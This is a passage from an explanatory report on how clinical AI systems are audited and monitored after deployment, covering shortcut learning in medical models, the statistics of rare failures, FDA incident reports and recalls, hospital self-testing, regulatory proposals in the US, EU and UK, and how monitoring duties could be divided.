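The team also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All scored similarly on the ordinary test. Hospitals do routine blood tests in the morning and often test sicker patients at other times too, so a model can learn about risk from when tests are done. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. After these changes, the versions did worse and their scores spread further apart. The changes reversed decisions for mostly different patients in two versions that differed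 only in their starting values.

Kidney function varies somewhat during the day, so a model may have good reason to use the time. But in a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time did just as well on the ordinary test. A developer could therefore have removed the dependence on the timetable with no apparent loss of accuracy.

Language models can vary in the same way. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The versions' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Accuracy was almost unrelated to how much a version relied on stereotypes, so choosing the most accurate one would not have avoided the problem. In medicine, two language models with the same examination score could differ in how much a patient's sex affects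 their advice.

Today's language models are far larger than BERT, and these experiments can't show how much the larger models vary. But size alone did not solve the problem for images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 copies of a large model that had first learned from about 300 million photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on ones with altered contrast.

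An audit of one trained copy of a model therefore may not apply to another, even if both have the same AUC. This matters for products that hospitals train locally, such as the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Developers could train several copies and keep the one that does best under difficult conditions, but they would have to know which conditions matter. In the language experiments, success on one difficult test was usually a poor guide to success on another.

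### What a clean record rules out

A test can also miss a rare failure. As in the Kenyan trial, *n* independent cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. At that rate, *p*, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is about 5%.

If a system has no failures in 3,000 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital network that used the system 100,000 times a year would have about 100 failures. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

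| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure | Failures a year at that rate in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 |

These limits hold only if the test cases are a random sample of future ones and someone would recognise every failure. The DeGrave and Zech studies show how easily the first condition can fail. If a system moves to a new hospital, 3,000 cases without a failure at the old one are weak evidence of its failure rate at the new one.

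Failures may also be concentrated in one kind of patient. Suppose 1 in 500 patients has an old metal implant that can make the system fail. A test of 3,000 patients would include about six of them, and no failures among six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in this group. 100,000 uses would include 200 such patients, and the system could fail on nearly 80 of them.

If auditors suspect the implants and find no failures among 300 patients who have them, the upper limit on the group's failure rate falls to 1%. A random sample would need about 150,000 patients to include 300 with the implants.

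### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Liu and colleagues count a model's correct answer as an error if it identified a skin cancer from a surgeon's ink marks, because such an answer predicts later errors. On a strict outcome view, a flawed way of reaching an answer matters only if it makes results worse.

The COVID-19 models support Liu and colleagues' argument, since many of the models' correct answers depended on markers that had no diagnostic value at other hospitals. But a feature can be reliable even if it does not help cause the disease. In the simulated kidney study by Carriero and colleagues, insulin prescriptions did not affect the kidneys but were a useful sign of diabetes.

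Some shortcuts stay accurate everywhere and still don't help doctors. Zech and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to associate portable X-rays with pneumonia, because staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. This shortcut might work in every hospital, but the doctor already knows that her patient is very ill. The accuracy figures would then be right, but only a study of decisions or patient outcomes would show that the model added little.

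Caruana says the model with the asthma pattern would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, and asthma patients did have a lower risk under that care.

Auditors can settle many of these disputes by testing how the output changes under other conditions. They can edit the ink out of a photograph and run the model again. If it no longer detects the cancer, it will probably miss cancers that nobody has marked, which are errors on the outcome view too. Auditors should still report correct outputs that fail this test separately from actual errors, because they have harmed no one. How much they matter depends on how often the tested condition occurs in practice. If 30% of future cancers are unmarked and the model misses half of those, it will miss 15% of all cancers for this reason. If surgeons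 always mark cancers first, it will miss none for this reason, but it will add nothing to the surgeon's judgement.

### Queries, training data and inside access

To edit out the ink, auditors only need to be able to submit images and see the results. Liu and colleagues think this access gives auditors most of what they need, but Casper and colleagues (2024) disagree. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, they argue that access to a model's parameters and internal calculations lets auditors search more effectively for inputs that make it fail, and that information about its development helps them design better tests.

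Rare failures are a partial argument for giving auditors access to a system's internals. An auditor who tests random cases needs about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one case in 100,000. Inside access could make the search much shorter, although an input found this way might never occur in a clinic.

The experiments in this section suggest that the training data can be at least as useful as the model's internals.

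| Method | Access needed | What it found | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at another hospital | Outputs and labelled cases | Pneumonia and COVID-19 models that did worse elsewhere | Shortcuts that work at both hospitals |
| Altering inputs | Outputs | Reliance on markers, shoulder position and the timing of blood tests | Features that nobody thinks of altering |
| Heat maps | Often the model's internals | Markers and image edges as possible shortcuts | Which feature within a region mattered |
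| Testing the dataset | Training data | Sharpness and contrast that gave away the diagnosis | Other properties, and whether a model uses them |
| Fitting a readable model | Training data | Asthma, lung disease and chest pain as signs of low risk | Patterns that the readable model doesn't learn |
| Training several copies | Training data and method | Models with equal scores that behave differently | Flaws that all the copies share |

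The asthma case is a strong counterexample to Liu and colleagues' claim that a good description of the training data is usually enough for an audit. Such a description might have listed how many patients had asthma, but it would probably not have shown that these patients died less often than others.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude instead from their study that AI developers should have to explain how a model works before anyone uses it on patients. Their heat maps helped them decide what to test, but averaging the X-rays in each collection also showed the differences in markers, without using a model. The strongest evidence came from swapping the markers, which required only the model's outputs.

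Heat maps can also mislead auditors, because a model whose map highlights the lungs may still be identifying the hospital rather than the disease. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem.

The researchers in these studies had the data and could train the models themselves, so their results don't show how much an auditor with only query access would have found. Hospitals often have only query access, especially if they use a language model that runs on another company's computers. They can still write pairs of cases that differ only in a detail that should not affect the advice, such as the sex of a patient with a broken wrist, then run each pair several times and check whether the answers consistently differ.

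## Who watches deployed systems: incident reports, surveys and regulation

Once a clinical AI system is in use, hospital staff, the developer and the regulator each have different information that could reveal a failure. Staff see the patients, the developer knows what has changed in the software, and the regulator hears about problems from many hospitals. In the United States, the main official link between them is an incident reporting system that the FDA developed for hardware such as stents and hip implants. It suits sudden, visible faults better than a gradual loss of accuracy.

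### How a report reaches the FDA

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the FDA's reporting rules for medical devices. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five if urgent action is necessary to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. The FDA keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE.

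Someone has to suspect the device before an incident report is filed. That is likely when a glucose meter shows an absurd reading, but much less likely when a system becomes slightly worse for everyone. Suppose 50 hospitals each use a screening system on 1,000 patients a month, 2% of whom have the disease. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, each hospital goes from about two missed cases a month to about four. That is about 100 extra missed cases a month across all 50 hospitals, but each hospital has only two more, which could easily be chance, and can't tell which two of its four patients the system would have caught before.

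A doctor who suspects a problem with the software may still struggle to fill in the incident report form. Babic and colleagues point out that drift, bias against a group of patients and poor performance on rare disorders don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction, because the software is running as its maker built it.

US law excludes certain decision-support and administrative software from the definition of a medical device, so these tools fall outside the system for overseeing devices. 24x7 notes this exclusion in its account of hospitals' comments to the FDA.

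### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with their table, in which the four most reported product types make up 82%.

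The high number of reports about these two products doesn't show that they are bad. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so failure rates can't be compared, and the two makers may have reported problems more diligently than others.

The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but in one the family said the device was not involved, and in the other nothing indicated that it was.

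Recalls are another possible sign of trouble, though a recall can mean correcting a device on site as well as withdrawing it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to July 2023, of which 5.2% had adverse event reports and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. The lower rates could mean either that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to see.

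In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and looked for each one in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where the team found a safety record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
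| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no record in either source. The other 21 had at least one, but it may have come after the recall, because the team counted any record up to August 2024. The two sources also overlapped very little, so an American regulator who read only MAUDE would have missed 25 of the 77 devices with a known problem.

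Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. A system can affect a great many patients in 15 months.

Devices with a published clinical study had a lower recall rate (2.6%) than devices without one (7.8%). The gap shrinks when other differences between the devices are taken into account, which weakens the argument for more testing before sale. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. For a typical imaging device with no safety reports, the team's model estimates a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

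Another study of recalls, by Dai and colleagues, has prompted a similar argument. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes Dai as saying that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. But so few AI devices have been through trials of any kind that the same would probably be true of devices chosen at random.

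Incident reports can reveal a particular fault, and a single good report may be enough to act on. But they can't show how common the fault is, and an absence of reports is almost no evidence of accuracy.

### What hospitals check for themselves

Hospitals hold the records that could reveal a decline in a model's performance, but many don't check them. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. So about 40% of all the hospitals used a model and had tested its accuracy locally, and about 29% used one and had tested for bias.

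Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built the models themselves. These answers are self-reported and don't show how good the tests were. According to a later federal analysis, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024.

The differences in resources matter because monitoring takes almost as much work at a small hospital as at a large one. Suppose a hospital has 30 AI products and checks 100 records a month for each. At ten minutes a record, that takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. A rural hospital with a tenth of the patients needs as many records for an equally precise estimate, and may not have that many to check. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* asks the FDA to keep this burden down and to consider monitoring requirements for manufacturers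 instead.

Patients at poorly resourced hospitals may be doubly disadvantaged, because their hospitals are less likely to resemble the ones that supplied the training data and less likely to notice if the model fails.

### Clearance by comparison

American rules don't fill this gap before a device is sold. Over 96% of AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association. This route requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

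The route doesn't generally require a clinical study. The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a long chain of equivalent products may have no evidence about patient outcomes anywhere in it. This helps explain why so few devices have such evidence.

A maker normally needs a new clearance to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety. This is slow for software that its developer could improve every month, so the FDA now accepts predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without seeking another clearance.

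An update plan might let a maker retrain a fracture detector on images from new scanners as long as its sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of X-rays. Such plans are a sensible way to handle foreseeable updates, but a new version could pass this test and still do worse in a hospital with different patients. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, wants the FDA to use these plans more widely. The case for this would be stronger if each plan also required the maker to compare the old and new versions' results in clinical use.

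Such a plan also covers only changes to the product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that under the FDA's quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but performance can drift without a design change.

### Trading uncertainty before sale for monitoring after it

These difficulties are greater for generative AI. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way at the time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA had given "Breakthrough" status to at least two products that draft chest X-ray reports. That status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

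The paper proposes to judge risk on two scales, described by Mondaq (2026). One is how far the device acts for itself:

- giving information, such as a risk score for a future heart problem
- directing someone to act, for instance by strongly advising emergency care
- taking an action under a clinician's supervision
- acting entirely alone

The other scale measures the harm a wrong output would cause. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

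Testing before sale would resemble the training of doctors. The maker would first run the device on benchmark tests, similar to board examinations, and then confirm its performance with clinical evidence, which could range from recorded cases or a silent trial to a randomised trial. After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real answers and watch for falling performance.

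The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. A good argument for this is that no test before sale can cover every conversation patients will have with a chatbot, and that delaying a helpful device keeps it from people who would benefit.

Suppose a maker tests a device on 50 sick patients and it catches 45. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. A similar result in another 150 sick patients would narrow the interval to about 85% to 94%. The FDA could require those 150 before sale or let the maker collect them afterwards. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the device will miss about 15 more of the 150 than it would at 90%. After sale, some of these patients may be sent home because the device found nothing, whereas in a silent trial they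 would have received ordinary care.

The trade also fails if the 150 outcomes never reach anyone who can act on them. Incident reports would not supply them, for the reasons above, and the maker has no automatic right to see a hospital's records. The trade is most defensible when outcomes arrive within days, only a few hospitals have the device at first, and the maker has agreed in advance what result would end the device's use. For a device that predicts cancer over five years, the outcomes would arrive much too late for monitoring to replace evidence before sale.

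Lenz adds that the FDA has proposed such a trade before, in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The monitoring proposals may also need new legal powers.

### What followed the consultation

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

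Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500, with widely differing advice. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that organisations of healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber supports the two scales in principle, but fears that a small difference in where the FDA places a device could bring a much heavier burden and tempt makers to design around the boundary.

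*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November the FDA still only planned to develop a policy. The head of its digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance. That guidance could take a while. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case and accepted its first change control plans as early as 2020.

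Congress may act separately. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts more weight on collecting data after sale than the American rules do. Manufacturers must actively gather information on how their devices perform, not just wait for complaints, and must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious. This is better suited to detecting a gradual decline, but it still depends on someone recognising each missed case as an incident.

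The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Developers must have a monitoring plan. Organisations that use the systems, including hospitals, must assign competent people to oversee them, keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. American device law largely doesn't give hospitals this legal role.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

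In Great Britain, stricter surveillance rules for device makers took effect in June 2025. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also works with developers through its AI Airlock programme to find out how existing rules apply to particular AI products. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight to products in real-world use during 2026, and that patients will benefit only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

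### ECRI's plan to track devices in hospitals

The FDA has begun to fund some monitoring of deployed systems. On 18 November 2026 the head of ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, announced a contract with the agency to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) said it would recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data on the devices they use, and post the results on a public dashboard. It will also test selected devices in its own laboratory.

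This addresses two weaknesses of incident reports. The data should include patients for whom nothing went visibly wrong, so ECRI can calculate rates. ECRI can also compare results from many hospitals, so a hospital that sees two extra missed cases could learn that 49 others have seen the same.

The dashboard's usefulness depends largely on what it measures, which ECRI has not announced. Alert counts and processing times would reveal little about how patients fare. Measuring sensitivity would require someone to follow up the patients whom the devices cleared. Hospitals that volunteer probably have better data and more staff than those that don't, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere. The project can cover only some of the more than 1,600 AI devices authorised in the United States.

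ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Incident reports and data analysis could work well together, since a report can suggest what to look for in the data.

### Dividing the work

There is no agreement on who should monitor deployed clinical AI. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, panel members debated whether manufacturers, health systems or the agency should be accountable for generative devices, RAPS reported. When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in use, hospitals and surgeons said manufacturers should do it, while manufacturers opposed new general requirements (MedTech Dive describes more than 100 comments).

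No developer, hospital or regulator can monitor a deployed clinical AI system alone. The developer usually doesn't learn what happened to the patients. The hospital has the outcomes, but it may not know that the supplier has changed the model, and it has too few cases to detect most declines in performance quickly. The regulator has legal power but sees mainly what others send it.

Developers and hospitals may also have reasons not to look for faults. A developer that finds one may lose sales, and a hospital that finds one may have to explain why it didn't look sooner. A workable division of monitoring would give each task to whoever has the information for it and require the others to supply anything missing.

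| Task | Who should do it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Record outcomes and link them to the system's outputs | The hospital | The model version and a log of outputs from the developer |
| Set the alarm threshold | The hospital's clinicians, above a minimum fixed by the regulator | The developer's test results |
| Overrule a single output | The treating clinician | Time and permission to disagree |
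| Suspend the system | A named senior clinician | A working alternative |
| Find the cause and repair it | The developer | Examples of errors from the hospital |
| Approve the restart | A hospital committee | Results of a silent test of the repaired version |
| Combine results from many hospitals | An independent body | Counts from hospitals and version histories from developers |

Clinicians should set the threshold because they know how a missed case harms their patients and what they could use instead of the system. The regulator's minimum prevents a hospital from setting the threshold so low that the alarm never sounds. Both the threshold and the minimum need to be in place before the system goes live.

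Health Data Management separates the power to overrule an output, to suspend a system across a unit and to restart it. This is useful because these decisions need different evidence. One alarming case can justify suspending a system, but restarting it requires a proper test. The contract should let the person responsible suspend the system without the supplier's consent. It should also exempt the hospital from paying for a system it has suspended for safety reasons, so that the finance department has no reason to object.

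Paying for monitoring is the hardest part. If each hospital pays for its own, the poorest will do the least. If developers pay, they will pass much of the cost on in their prices, but every hospital that buys the product will get the monitoring. The money should go to the independent body as a fixed fee for each hospital using the system, so that neither developers nor hospitals pay more when the body finds a fault. Small hospitals would still need public money to help them keep usable records, because those records partly benefit patients elsewhere.

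This division could easily leave out burdens that patients want counted. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that when a device misfires, patients experience extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. Few of these would count as serious injuries. Hospitals could count repeat visits using existing data, but they would have to ask patients about the rest.

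### Objections on cost and secrecy

Device makers say they already have to monitor their products. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports their view that the existing quality rules are sufficient, and AdvaMed told the FDA that duplicate requirements could undermine safety and innovation. The makers are right that a second set of forms would help nobody. But a maker can follow its quality procedures perfectly and still not know that its system has started to miss cancers in one hospital, because the procedures don't give it patients' outcomes. The useful new requirement would be for makers to receive outcome data, which they could use in their existing procedures.

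The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argues that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. But patients, scanners and treatments can still change while the model stays the same, which weakens this argument.

Cost is a fairer objection, particularly from small companies. Monitoring every product equally would waste money on software that rarely affects treatment. Manufacturers and hospitals both favour stricter requirements for riskier products. A low-risk tool might need a yearly check of recorded cases, while one that determines which patients go home would need continuous follow-up of outcomes. Sharing the work also reduces the cost, since 50 hospitals can each check a fiftieth of the records. This helps less when each hospital has tuned the model for itself, because the hospitals are then in effect using 50 different products.

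Developers also worry that audits will expose trade secrets. Monitoring outcomes requires very little secret information. The hospital needs to know which version produced each output and when, but not the parameters or the code. If an investigation needs more, the developer can show it to the regulator in confidence. The FDA's discussion paper suggests something similar for the general-purpose models on which many medical products will depend. Model developers could file information with the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Filing would be voluntary, so this would not help a device maker whose model supplier refused.

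For most monitoring, hospitals can keep patients' records private and send only monthly counts of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases for each version of the system and each patient group. Very small groups would need protection, because a count of one may identify a patient.

Secrecy about the results is harder to justify. A developer may fairly say that a bad figure reflects a hospital's slow response or unusual patients rather than the software. Publishing the operating point, patient mix and response times next to each figure would let readers judge that. Some contracts could still prevent hospitals from sharing their findings, so a hospital should check for such a clause before signing.
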